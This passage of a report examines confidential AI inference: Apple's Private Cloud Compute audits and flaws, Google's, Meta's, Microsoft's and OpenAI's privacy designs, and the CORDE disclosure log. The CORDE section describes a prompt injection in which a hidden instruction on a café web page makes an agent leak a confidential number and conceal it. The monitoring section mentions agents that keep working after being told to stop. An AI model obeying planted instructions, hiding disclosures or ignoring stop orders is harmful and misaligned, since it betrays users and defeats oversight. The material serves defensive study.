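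Apple runs the log, so it could show phones one version of it and researchers another (a split view). To detect this, researchers would have to compare the tree heads that phones receive with those in the public copy, using phones whose software reports the tree heads truthfully.

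## What outsiders have found in Private Cloud Compute

Apple controls most of the checks in PCC, so its privacy claims need evidence from people outside the company. Researchers have run the server software on their own Macs, reverse-engineered the software on users' devices, and experimented with the live service. An accounting firm has also audited how Apple prepares its servers.

### The research environment and the bounties

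Apple's Virtual Research Environment runs the same releases that phones accept, so a flaw found there probably exists on the production servers too. But its Secure Enclave is virtual, so tests there don't show how well the physical chip protects its keys. The environment also leaves out the gateway, load balancer and token services that surround a PCC server. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* points out that researchers can't install test programs on Apple's production servers. If the supplier's manager summarizes an email, a researcher can study how that release handles emails, but can't inspect the server that received the manager's email.

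Apple pays for serious flaws, with these maximum rewards:

| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| A remote attack that runs any code with any permissions | $1,000,000 |
| A remote attack that obtains users' request data outside the protected system | $250,000 |
| Access to request data or other sensitive user information from a privileged position in the network | $150,000 |
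| A way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover, from the same position | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure caused by a deployment or configuration mistake | $50,000 |

To qualify, a researcher must keep the flaw secret until Apple has released a fix and a security advisory. This denies attackers a head start, but it also lets Apple decide when users learn about it. According to *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026), Apple also limited the number of open reports after a flood of unvalidated AI findings, and the limit raised concerns that credible reports could be delayed.

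### A flaw that attestation did not reveal

A researcher at Sentry used the research environment to find CVE-2026-20685, the flaw for which Apple paid $150,000. It was in darwin-init, the program that downloads and installs a server's other software at startup. The program didn't properly check where a downloaded package would place its files, so a malicious package could write files elsewhere on the server's disk. One function that could have caught the problem was empty in Apple's published source code.

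The researcher used the flaw to plant a settings file that made the program that sends out a server's logs send its records to the researcher's own computer. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* lists what the records contained, including the app behind each request, request identifiers, response times and the number of tokens in each prompt. The list doesn't include the text of prompts or answers. Even so, Apple had promised that only log data it had reviewed in advance could leave a server, and its source code reportedly marks some of these details as unsuitable for public logs.

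Exploiting the flaw required a privileged position in the network, according to its official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), so an outsider sending ordinary requests could not have done it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated its severity 6.5 out of 10 and noted no known exploitation when the record appeared on May 18, 2026. The researcher tested the attack in the research environment, not on a production server.

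The attestation confirmed that the server had installed approved software, but it didn't cover the planted file because it didn't measure files on the writable part of the disk, some of which change how that software behaves. A phone would therefore have been unable to distinguish the altered server from a clean one. Apple's fixed list of permitted programs stops an attacker from adding a new program, but this attack only required giving new instructions to an approved one.

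Apple fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3 by improving how the software checks file locations, which blocks the route the researcher used. The official record doesn't indicate whether the attestation now covers the writable files, so another flaw that let an attacker change them might be just as hard for a phone to detect.

### Tests of the phone's software and the live service

In a study presented at the WiSec security conference in 2026, Dittmar and colleagues at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam and TU Darmstadt were the first to reverse-engineer the PCC software on users' Apple devices. They turned off some of a Mac mini's security protections and traced the messages between its background programs. They then confirmed that an iPhone 16 made for security research used the same implementation.

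The devices did use the protocol that Apple describes. The problems were in the tokens that let a device use PCC without revealing its owner. The researchers changed the tokens stored on a Mac and sent requests to Apple's live service. If the service had made every check in Apple's documentation and source code, it would have rejected all of these:

| What the researchers sent | Result |
|---|---|
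| One-time tokens with a long-lived token from a different Mac | Accepted |
| Expired one-time tokens | Rejected |
| A one-time token that they had already used | Accepted two to five times |
| A long-lived token consisting entirely of zeros | Rejected |
| A long-lived token with zeros in place of its signature | Accepted |

The researchers restarted the Mac and invalidated its long-lived token to check that a reused one-time token wasn't working only because an earlier connection was still open. The one-time token still worked a few times and then stopped. To block reuse, the gateway has to keep a record of every used token until it expires, which the researchers acknowledge is difficult. A group of gateways that share their records after a delay could explain the result, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

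These faults mainly weaken Apple's control over who uses its servers. The missing signature check doesn't give strangers access, because every request still needs a valid one-time token. The researchers warn that the missing check could matter later, since Apple plans to use the long-lived token to block abusive devices. They also obtained six long-lived tokens in a row from one device before Apple's limit stopped them. Each token allowed about 1,000 requests a day, although Apple's systems sometimes disabled one for a month or two after much less use.

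Another finding concerns users' privacy. In Privacy Pass, a public standard with a similar design, each token contains a random number. Apple's one-time tokens contain a hash instead:

number in one-time token = Hash(long-lived token, salt)

The salt is an extra value that comes with each one-time token. Anyone who has the salt and both tokens can recompute the hash and confirm that the tokens belong together. Doing this for several requests would show that they came from the same device. It wouldn't show whose device it was, unless one of the requests contained identifying information. An email about the construction dispute, for example, would probably contain the manager's name.

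The researchers write that this could seriously affect privacy, depending on who can see the salt. Apple reduces the risk by giving all three values only to the server that handles the request. That server receives the long-lived token with every request, so a compromised server could recognize repeat requests from one device even without the salt. Spreading each device's requests across many servers limits how many any one server sees.

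Dittmar and colleagues reported the problems to Apple before submitting their paper. Apple clarified its documentation but didn't change the protocol or the checks.

### Why the live service can differ from the published code

The live service skipped a check that appears in the published source code, even though phones accept only servers that run publicly logged software. This was possible partly because phones attest only some of PCC's components.

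The gateway is supposed to reject used tokens. Phones don't require attestation from the gateway, because Apple designed PCC to protect requests even if an attacker controls the gateway. Accepting a token five times is a fault in the service, but it doesn't contradict the attestation.

The signature on the long-lived token is harder to explain, because the PCC server should check it, and phones do attest that server. Dittmar and colleagues conclude that the check exists but that Apple doesn't seem to have activated it. If so, the server could be running exactly the program in the log with the check switched off. The attestation would be correct, but someone who had read the source code would still misunderstand what the server does.

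The program on the server might also differ from the published source. Researchers can't rule this out by compiling the source themselves, because Apple's builds aren't reproducible, but they could use the research environment to look for the check in the compiled server program. Dittmar and colleagues concentrated on users' devices and the live service, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

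A phone also can't tell whether an approved program does something its user wouldn't want. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* demonstrates this for Apple Reference Image, a feature that uses PCC to confirm that a photo came from a real iPhone camera, which requires PCC to decrypt the raw photo. The paper describes a simple imitation of PCC with two server programs, both listed in its log. One only processed the photo, while the other also calculated and kept a gradient, which records how a neural network would adjust its weights to learn from the photo.

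The simulated phone accepted both programs, and they returned identical files for all 27 test photos. But the gradient, only about 48 kilobytes, was enough to reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version of the photo almost perfectly.

The experiment isn't evidence that Apple trains models on users' photos. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) had called on Apple to say whether it would ever use PCC for training, but the new paper doesn't claim that Apple does. The imitation has no outside researchers examining the logged programs. In the real system, those researchers are the most likely to notice the second program, if Apple publishes it and they know what to look for.

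### Testing which model answers

Users can't identify the model on a PCC server from the published evidence, so outsiders have to judge it by its answers. Apple offers no general chat interface, but Dittmar and colleagues built one by sending their own requests to the Mac's PCC software. They gave the model thousands of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and a harder version of it.

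When the researchers showed the model five example questions first, as Apple had done in 2024, it scored noticeably lower than Apple had reported. When they asked it to reason step by step instead, its score was between Apple's 2024 and 2025 results. Apple's servers may run a slightly different model from the one in its published tests, but the researchers think differences in configuration and setup are a more likely explanation.

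They also checked whether Apple changed the model during the study, which ran from December 2025 to early March 2026. They repeated selected questions and got the same results, even though Apple and Google had announced a new model in January. This is good evidence that Apple didn't switch to a very different model, but weaker evidence against a small change, such as quantization, which might not affect the answers to those questions.

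The answers also showed no influence from earlier requests. This is consistent with the server deleting its data, but a server could also keep a copy and never use it in an answer.

### What the auditors examined

Ernst & Young audited a part of PCC that researchers can't reach, Apple's controls over preparing and certifying servers. These controls are meant to prevent false server certificates, which neither the software log nor the research environment would reveal. In an opinion dated June 25, 2026, Ernst & Young concluded that the controls worked well enough from May 2025 through April 2026 to give reasonable assurance that Apple met its commitments.

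The audit produces a SOC 3 report, a standard type of report on a company's internal controls. Apple commissions a new one every quarter, covering the previous 12 months. The published report gives the auditors' conclusion but not the results of individual tests, so readers can't judge how thorough the tests were.

The audit's scope is narrow. One of its criteria, "processing integrity", covers the process of preparing the servers, not whether they run the right model and return its answers unaltered. The auditors give no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, or on the company's wider cybersecurity program. The audit also excludes the data center companies that guard some of the servers. Apple reviews those companies' own audit reports once a year.

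The auditors also restrict who may rely on the report. They wrote it for Apple, its enterprise customers, and members of a program that lends special iPhones to security researchers. Other people, including ordinary iPhone users, may read it only at their own risk.

### What each kind of inspection can detect

The methods have different blind spots:

| Problem | Research environment and published code | Tests of devices and the live service | Audit |
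|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the server software | Yes, if researchers find it | Only if it affects the service's responses | No |
| A security check switched off on the live servers | No | Sometimes | No |
| Phone software that accepts unlisted servers | Partly, from the published source | Yes, on the devices tested | No |
| A certificate for a computer that isn't a PCC server | No | Unlikely | Possibly |
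| A server program that secretly keeps requests | Yes, if researchers find the code | No | No |
| A different model | No | Only if its answers differ noticeably | No |

The missing signature check shows why the methods work best together. Someone who read only the source code would have assumed that the server made the check. Testing only the live service wouldn't have revealed that Apple had written one. The settings file that Sentry's researcher planted would have been hard to find from outside, because the server could have kept answering normally while its logs went to an attacker.

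Combining the methods still leaves gaps. If Apple switched on a harmful option only on its production servers, researchers might find the option in the published program but couldn't tell that it was in use. An option that copied requests wouldn't change the answers, so tests of the live service wouldn't reveal it either.

Apple has promised a research mode for live servers in Google's data centers, which could close part of this gap. Researchers in Apple's bounty program could then test the actual processors, GPUs and security chips instead of a virtual machine on a Mac. But a server in research mode might have different settings from one that handles users' requests, so researchers would also need evidence of the production settings.

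None of the completed inspections covers the Google servers. Dittmar and colleagues finished their measurements in March 2026, and the audit period ended on April 30, more than five weeks before Apple announced the expansion. The audit report describes only servers with Apple's own chips.

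## How other AI services use attestation and logs

An iPhone checks the measurements of each PCC server it might use against Apple's public log. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have announced or proposed methods to keep their own staff from reading users' requests, but these methods differ in how much a user can check.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to let phones use Gemini models too large to run on the device. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) gives screen content, audio and end-to-end encrypted messages as examples of the data involved. The models run on TPUs, AI chips that Google designs, so the service does not use NVIDIA's confidential mode.

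The servers around the TPUs run in confidential VMs on AMD processors. Google describes the TPU platform as "hardened", with protections comparable to those of a typical TEE. The platform relies on Google's Titan security chip and gives administrators no shell access.

A request takes this route:

1. The phone sends it through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides the phone's internet address from Google.
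2. A frontend server receives it and passes it to another server, which chooses a TPU.
3. The TPU runs the model.
4. A safety server checks the answer for copyrighted material and violations of Google's policies.

The main difference from Apple's design is in who checks the frontend server. The phone's software contains a fixed public key, and an internal Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore decrypts data for the frontend only if the frontend presents a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages all the tasks in Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token only after checking the frontend's attestation:

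phone trusts key → Keystore checks token → Borg Prime checks attestation

The phone therefore receives confirmation that Google's systems approved the server, but it doesn't compare the server's measurements with a public list. If Borg Prime approved an altered frontend, the phone would connect as usual.

Google publishes the hash of each Private AI Compute server program in a public ledger before the program handles requests. In the first release, outsiders could see the hashes but not the programs. The ledger covers application programs, and Google did not promise to list hashes of the Gemini weights. It planned to later let experts inspect the attestation evidence and more of the programs, and to extend its bug bounty to the service. Pixel owners can already see in their phone's network log when the phone has used the service.

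### The NCC Group assessment

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system in place of public verification. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) summarizes the review, which ten consultants did remotely between April and September 2025. They spent 21 person-days on the overall design, 20 on encryption and attestation, and 44 on selected components. Writing and reviewing the public summary took another 15.

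They reported 11 findings and rated three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium findings were ways to exhaust a program's memory by sending it too much data. These could interrupt the service but would not expose requests.

The third could reveal who sent a request. Before using the service, a phone identifies itself to one Google server and receives a blind-signed token, much as an iPhone does. The token doesn't link the phone to its later request, but the timing might. If a phone identifies itself at 10:02:14 and an unusually large document reaches the model a second later, Google could guess that they belong together, and it could be certain if only one user was active at that moment. Anderson and colleagues consider this hard to exploit because many people use the service at once. They still call timing the most prominent privacy risk, since a single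 insider might be able to exploit it and would probably escape notice.

One of the smaller observations concerns a function in the open-source library that secures the phone's connection. The function checks that each successful attestation result belongs to the current connection, but if there are no successful results to check, it reports success. The reviewers didn't count this as a finding, because other code should prevent that situation, but they recommended that the function report a failure instead.

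They also found an ambiguity in the instructions for auditing Google's log. An auditor identifies a set of signing keys by joining three values with spaces and hashing the result. These two sets of values produce the same text, and therefore the same hash:

| Address | Configuration | Key name | Text to hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| david | alice bob | charlie | david alice bob charlie |
| david | alice | bob charlie | david alice bob charlie |

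The practical effect seemed minimal. More seriously, the instructions didn't explain how to confirm that the signing keys were the right ones, so an auditor who followed them would also have accepted signatures from an attacker's keys. The example data omitted the check that an entry was in Sigstore's public log. Google said the procedure was still in development.

When NCC Group published the summary, Google was working on the two memory problems and designing a fix for a weakness in the connection protocol. Google said it had already corrected a log-checking tool that could display an attacker's text as if it were a valid result. The reviewers understood that a fix for the timing problem was in development, while Google argues in its published reply that the number of users already provides enough protection. The summary lists none of the 11 findings as fixed.

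The reviewers had to take much of the system on trust. The assessment excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform and the phone apps. The reviewers had no direct access, so Google crashed three programs during a screen-sharing session to show that a crashing program doesn't save a copy of its memory. The reviewers couldn't confirm Google's statement that only those three programs handle raw user data. They only briefly looked through the more than 370 internal services that the programs are allowed to contact, and a malicious program could ignore those limits.

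Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design protects users well against a rogue employee but not against Google acting as a whole. Google could have Borg Prime approve a frontend that copies every request. They regard this power as unavoidable because Google also designs the TPUs, which process data unencrypted, and could build a hidden channel into them.

That argument is right about the chips but doesn't justify leaving the software checks to Google. Altering a chip takes a long time and leaves physical evidence. Approving an altered program takes only a change to Google's internal systems, and no phone would detect that change. Public attestation would leave Google in control but make this easier attack much riskier. The reviewers expected Google's planned attestation to make even a court-ordered attack detectable. As of the November 2025 summary, only Google and auditors it admitted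 to its internal systems could check what was running.

### Meta and Microsoft

In Meta's system, the phone does more of the checking. Private Processing, announced in April 2025, handles optional AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them, and sending them to an ordinary AI server would remove that protection. Private Processing instead uses confidential VMs and GPUs in confidential mode. Before sending anything, the phone compares the server's measurements with a ledger that another company keeps. Meta would therefore need that company's help to show phones and researchers different versions of the ledger.

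The phone's check depends on a form of attested TLS. In September 2026, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still listed a Meta system among those vulnerable to relay attacks.

Microsoft announced a preview of confidential inferencing on Azure in September 2024, starting with a speech transcription model. The customer's software encrypts each request with a public key. A key service, which itself runs in a TEE, releases the private key only to VMs that pass attestation. The customer's software checks evidence about the key service and its rules, then relies on that service to check the VMs that run the model. Microsoft also planned to register models in its transparency ledger, whereas Google's list covers only programs.

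| Service | Who checks the model's server | Public record of the software |
|---|---|---|
| Google, first release (2025) | Google's internal systems | Google's own ledger of program hashes |
| Meta, as announced (2025) | The user's phone | A ledger kept by another company |
| Microsoft, preview (2024) | A key service in a TEE, which the customer's software checks | Microsoft's transparency ledger |

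Google's and Meta's services wouldn't help the contractor and the supplier, because each handles features of its company's own apps and doesn't let users choose a model. With Microsoft's service, a registered model would help them only if they could link its log entry to weights they had agreed on, as Tinfoil's customers can.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have announced

OpenAI and Anthropic have both worked on confidential inference, but it is not clear that either had put it into general service by November 2026. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, published that month, describes Microsoft's offering as an existing service and the other two companies' efforts as "underway".

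Under the design principles that Anthropic published with Pattern Labs in June 2025, customers don't get a server whose measurements they can check. Anthropic has since adopted a policy of keeping more data for its strongest models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that business customers who wanted to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had to accept 30 days of retention.

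OpenAI announced Private Intelligence at its developer conference on September 29, 2026. According to *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, a Chinese-language account by 赛博禅心 (2026), it covers private inference and safety reviews that don't require stored content. The safety reviews build on Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI had previewed in August. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a blog post by the consultancy Convective, dates the start of that system's rollout to September 22.

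Accounts of OpenAI's progress differ, perhaps because "private" can describe both a product that limits what staff can read and one that proves which program handles a request. In its August description of Private Safety Processing, OpenAI promises to limit what staff can read but does not mention attestation or a public log.

### Misuse monitoring

AI companies also have a reason to read requests. Someone planning a cyberattack might split the work into questions that each look like routine research. The company may miss the plan unless it can read the questions and link them.

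Google's system can check one answer at a time, because its safety server runs inside the protected environment. But the relay and the anonymous tokens are supposed to prevent Google from telling whether two requests came from the same person, which makes it hard to notice a pattern of misuse.

Keeping readable records for 30 days solves the monitoring problem by giving up much of the confidentiality. OpenAI's alternative concerns customers with Zero Data Retention, an arrangement in which OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its existing safety systems for these customers review each interaction separately. Private Safety Processing adds a review of related interactions:

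1. The customer's content stays in storage that the customer controls. In a second option, still in development in August, OpenAI stores it encrypted with the customer's keys.
2. An automated system examines related interactions for signs of misuse. It can also look for an AI agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop.
3. If the system finds a problem, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, but not the content.
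4. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate. To appeal, the customer can choose to share the relevant content with OpenAI.

OpenAI makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report apparent cases.

This arrangement mainly changes who keeps the records. The automated system needs past interactions to find a pattern, so somebody still has to store them. The system also has to read them unencrypted, even if OpenAI's employees never hold the customer's keys. Without attestation, customers have only OpenAI's promise about which program reads them and what it can send out.

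Even limited alerts can also leak a customer's data if there are enough of them. If each alert can name one of eight categories and one of four levels of severity (numbers invented for this example), it has 32 possible values, or 5 bits of information. A thousand alerts could then carry 5,000 bits, enough for about 600 letters of ordinary text. An altered review program could use them to spell out a customer's secrets, and each alert would look normal. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* identifies this cumulative disclosure as an open problem.

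OpenAI is considering stronger technical guarantees. In the abstract of the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the company's Private Stack team, proposes combining safety checks with confidential computing and remote attestation. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

### CORDE and a log of disclosures

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* proposes a different compromise in a system called CORDE, which keeps a user's data inside the protected machine by default. Before any data leaves, the machine must record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log the user can read. The rule applies to outside websites as well as to the AI company, because an AI agent often has to send part of a request elsewhere to search the web or use another service.

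The paper demonstrates this with an agent that leaks a secret. A user gives the agent a confidential reference number and tells it not to share the number. Later, the user asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains a hidden instruction to send the number to another address without mentioning it. The agent sends the number and tells the user only the opening hours.

CORDE doesn't stop the leak, but the user finds the number and the receiving address in the log. The user reports the incident to the AI company without revealing the number. A second AI agent inside the protected machine reads the saved conversation and traces the leak to the web page. The company learns what went wrong from the agent's report, which leaves out the number, and doesn't read the conversation itself. The log records the report before the company receives it.

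The AI service and the log run in separate TEEs. A programming library marks all data derived from a user's request, including summaries and search queries. The service can send marked data out only after the log confirms an entry, and each confirmation allows one transmission to the recipient named in it. If the log is unavailable, marked data stays in the service's TEE.

The company runs the log, so users also need to detect missing entries. The log numbers each user's entries from 1. When a user asks to read them, the user's software sends a new nonce and the log returns a signed statement with the number of the latest entry:

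signed statement = Sign(user, nonce, latest entry number)

If the statement gives 7 as the latest number and the user receives entries 1 to 4, 6 and 7, the software detects that entry 5 is missing. Users also check that the AI service writes to the same log they read, which prevents a split view. The log holds the keys to saved conversations and releases them only to approved servers tied to that log, so the company can't open an old conversation on a server that keeps no records.

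The researchers tested the delay on Azure, using an H100 in confidential mode and Qwen3-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights. They ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Both setups ran in a TEE, so the comparison measures only the cost of CORDE:

| | Without CORDE | With CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 seconds | 154.34 seconds |
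| Outside requests per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |
| Tasks completed successfully | 13.28% | 13.28% |

CORDE increased the average time by 0.44 percent. Measured directly, logging took slightly more time, at 0.80 seconds per task, or 0.52 percent. All 13,402 outside requests matched their log entries.

The percentage is small partly because the model was slow. Each log entry took about 43 milliseconds regardless of the model's speed, so if the tasks had taken a tenth of the time, the same logging would have added about 5 percent. The model also failed most of the tasks, with or without CORDE, so a more capable agent might contact outside services at a different rate. Capacity seems less of a problem, since the log handled 877 entries per second in a separate test, enough for about 7,300 such tasks at once.

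CORDE assumes that the AI company would read users' data if it could do so unnoticed, but would avoid anything that left visible evidence. The company could follow the rules and still hide what it takes, for example by encrypting a user's records with its own key before logging them. The user would see an entry of unreadable text, and CORDE assumes that the company avoids this because the entry would remain available for later scrutiny.

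Someone also has to confirm that the approved software records every disclosure. The library automatically checks much of the agent's code, but not the program that runs the model. The paper leaves the remaining review to users who read the source code or to an auditor. It also assumes that the TEEs are secure. An operator with a stolen attestation key could read requests and record nothing.

The log complicates misuse monitoring because users can read any alert the AI company receives about them and learn which requests attracted attention. This helps an innocent user challenge a mistake, but it also helps an attacker work out how to avoid the next alert. The problem is milder in OpenAI's system because the full alert goes to the business customer, who may not be the person misusing the model.
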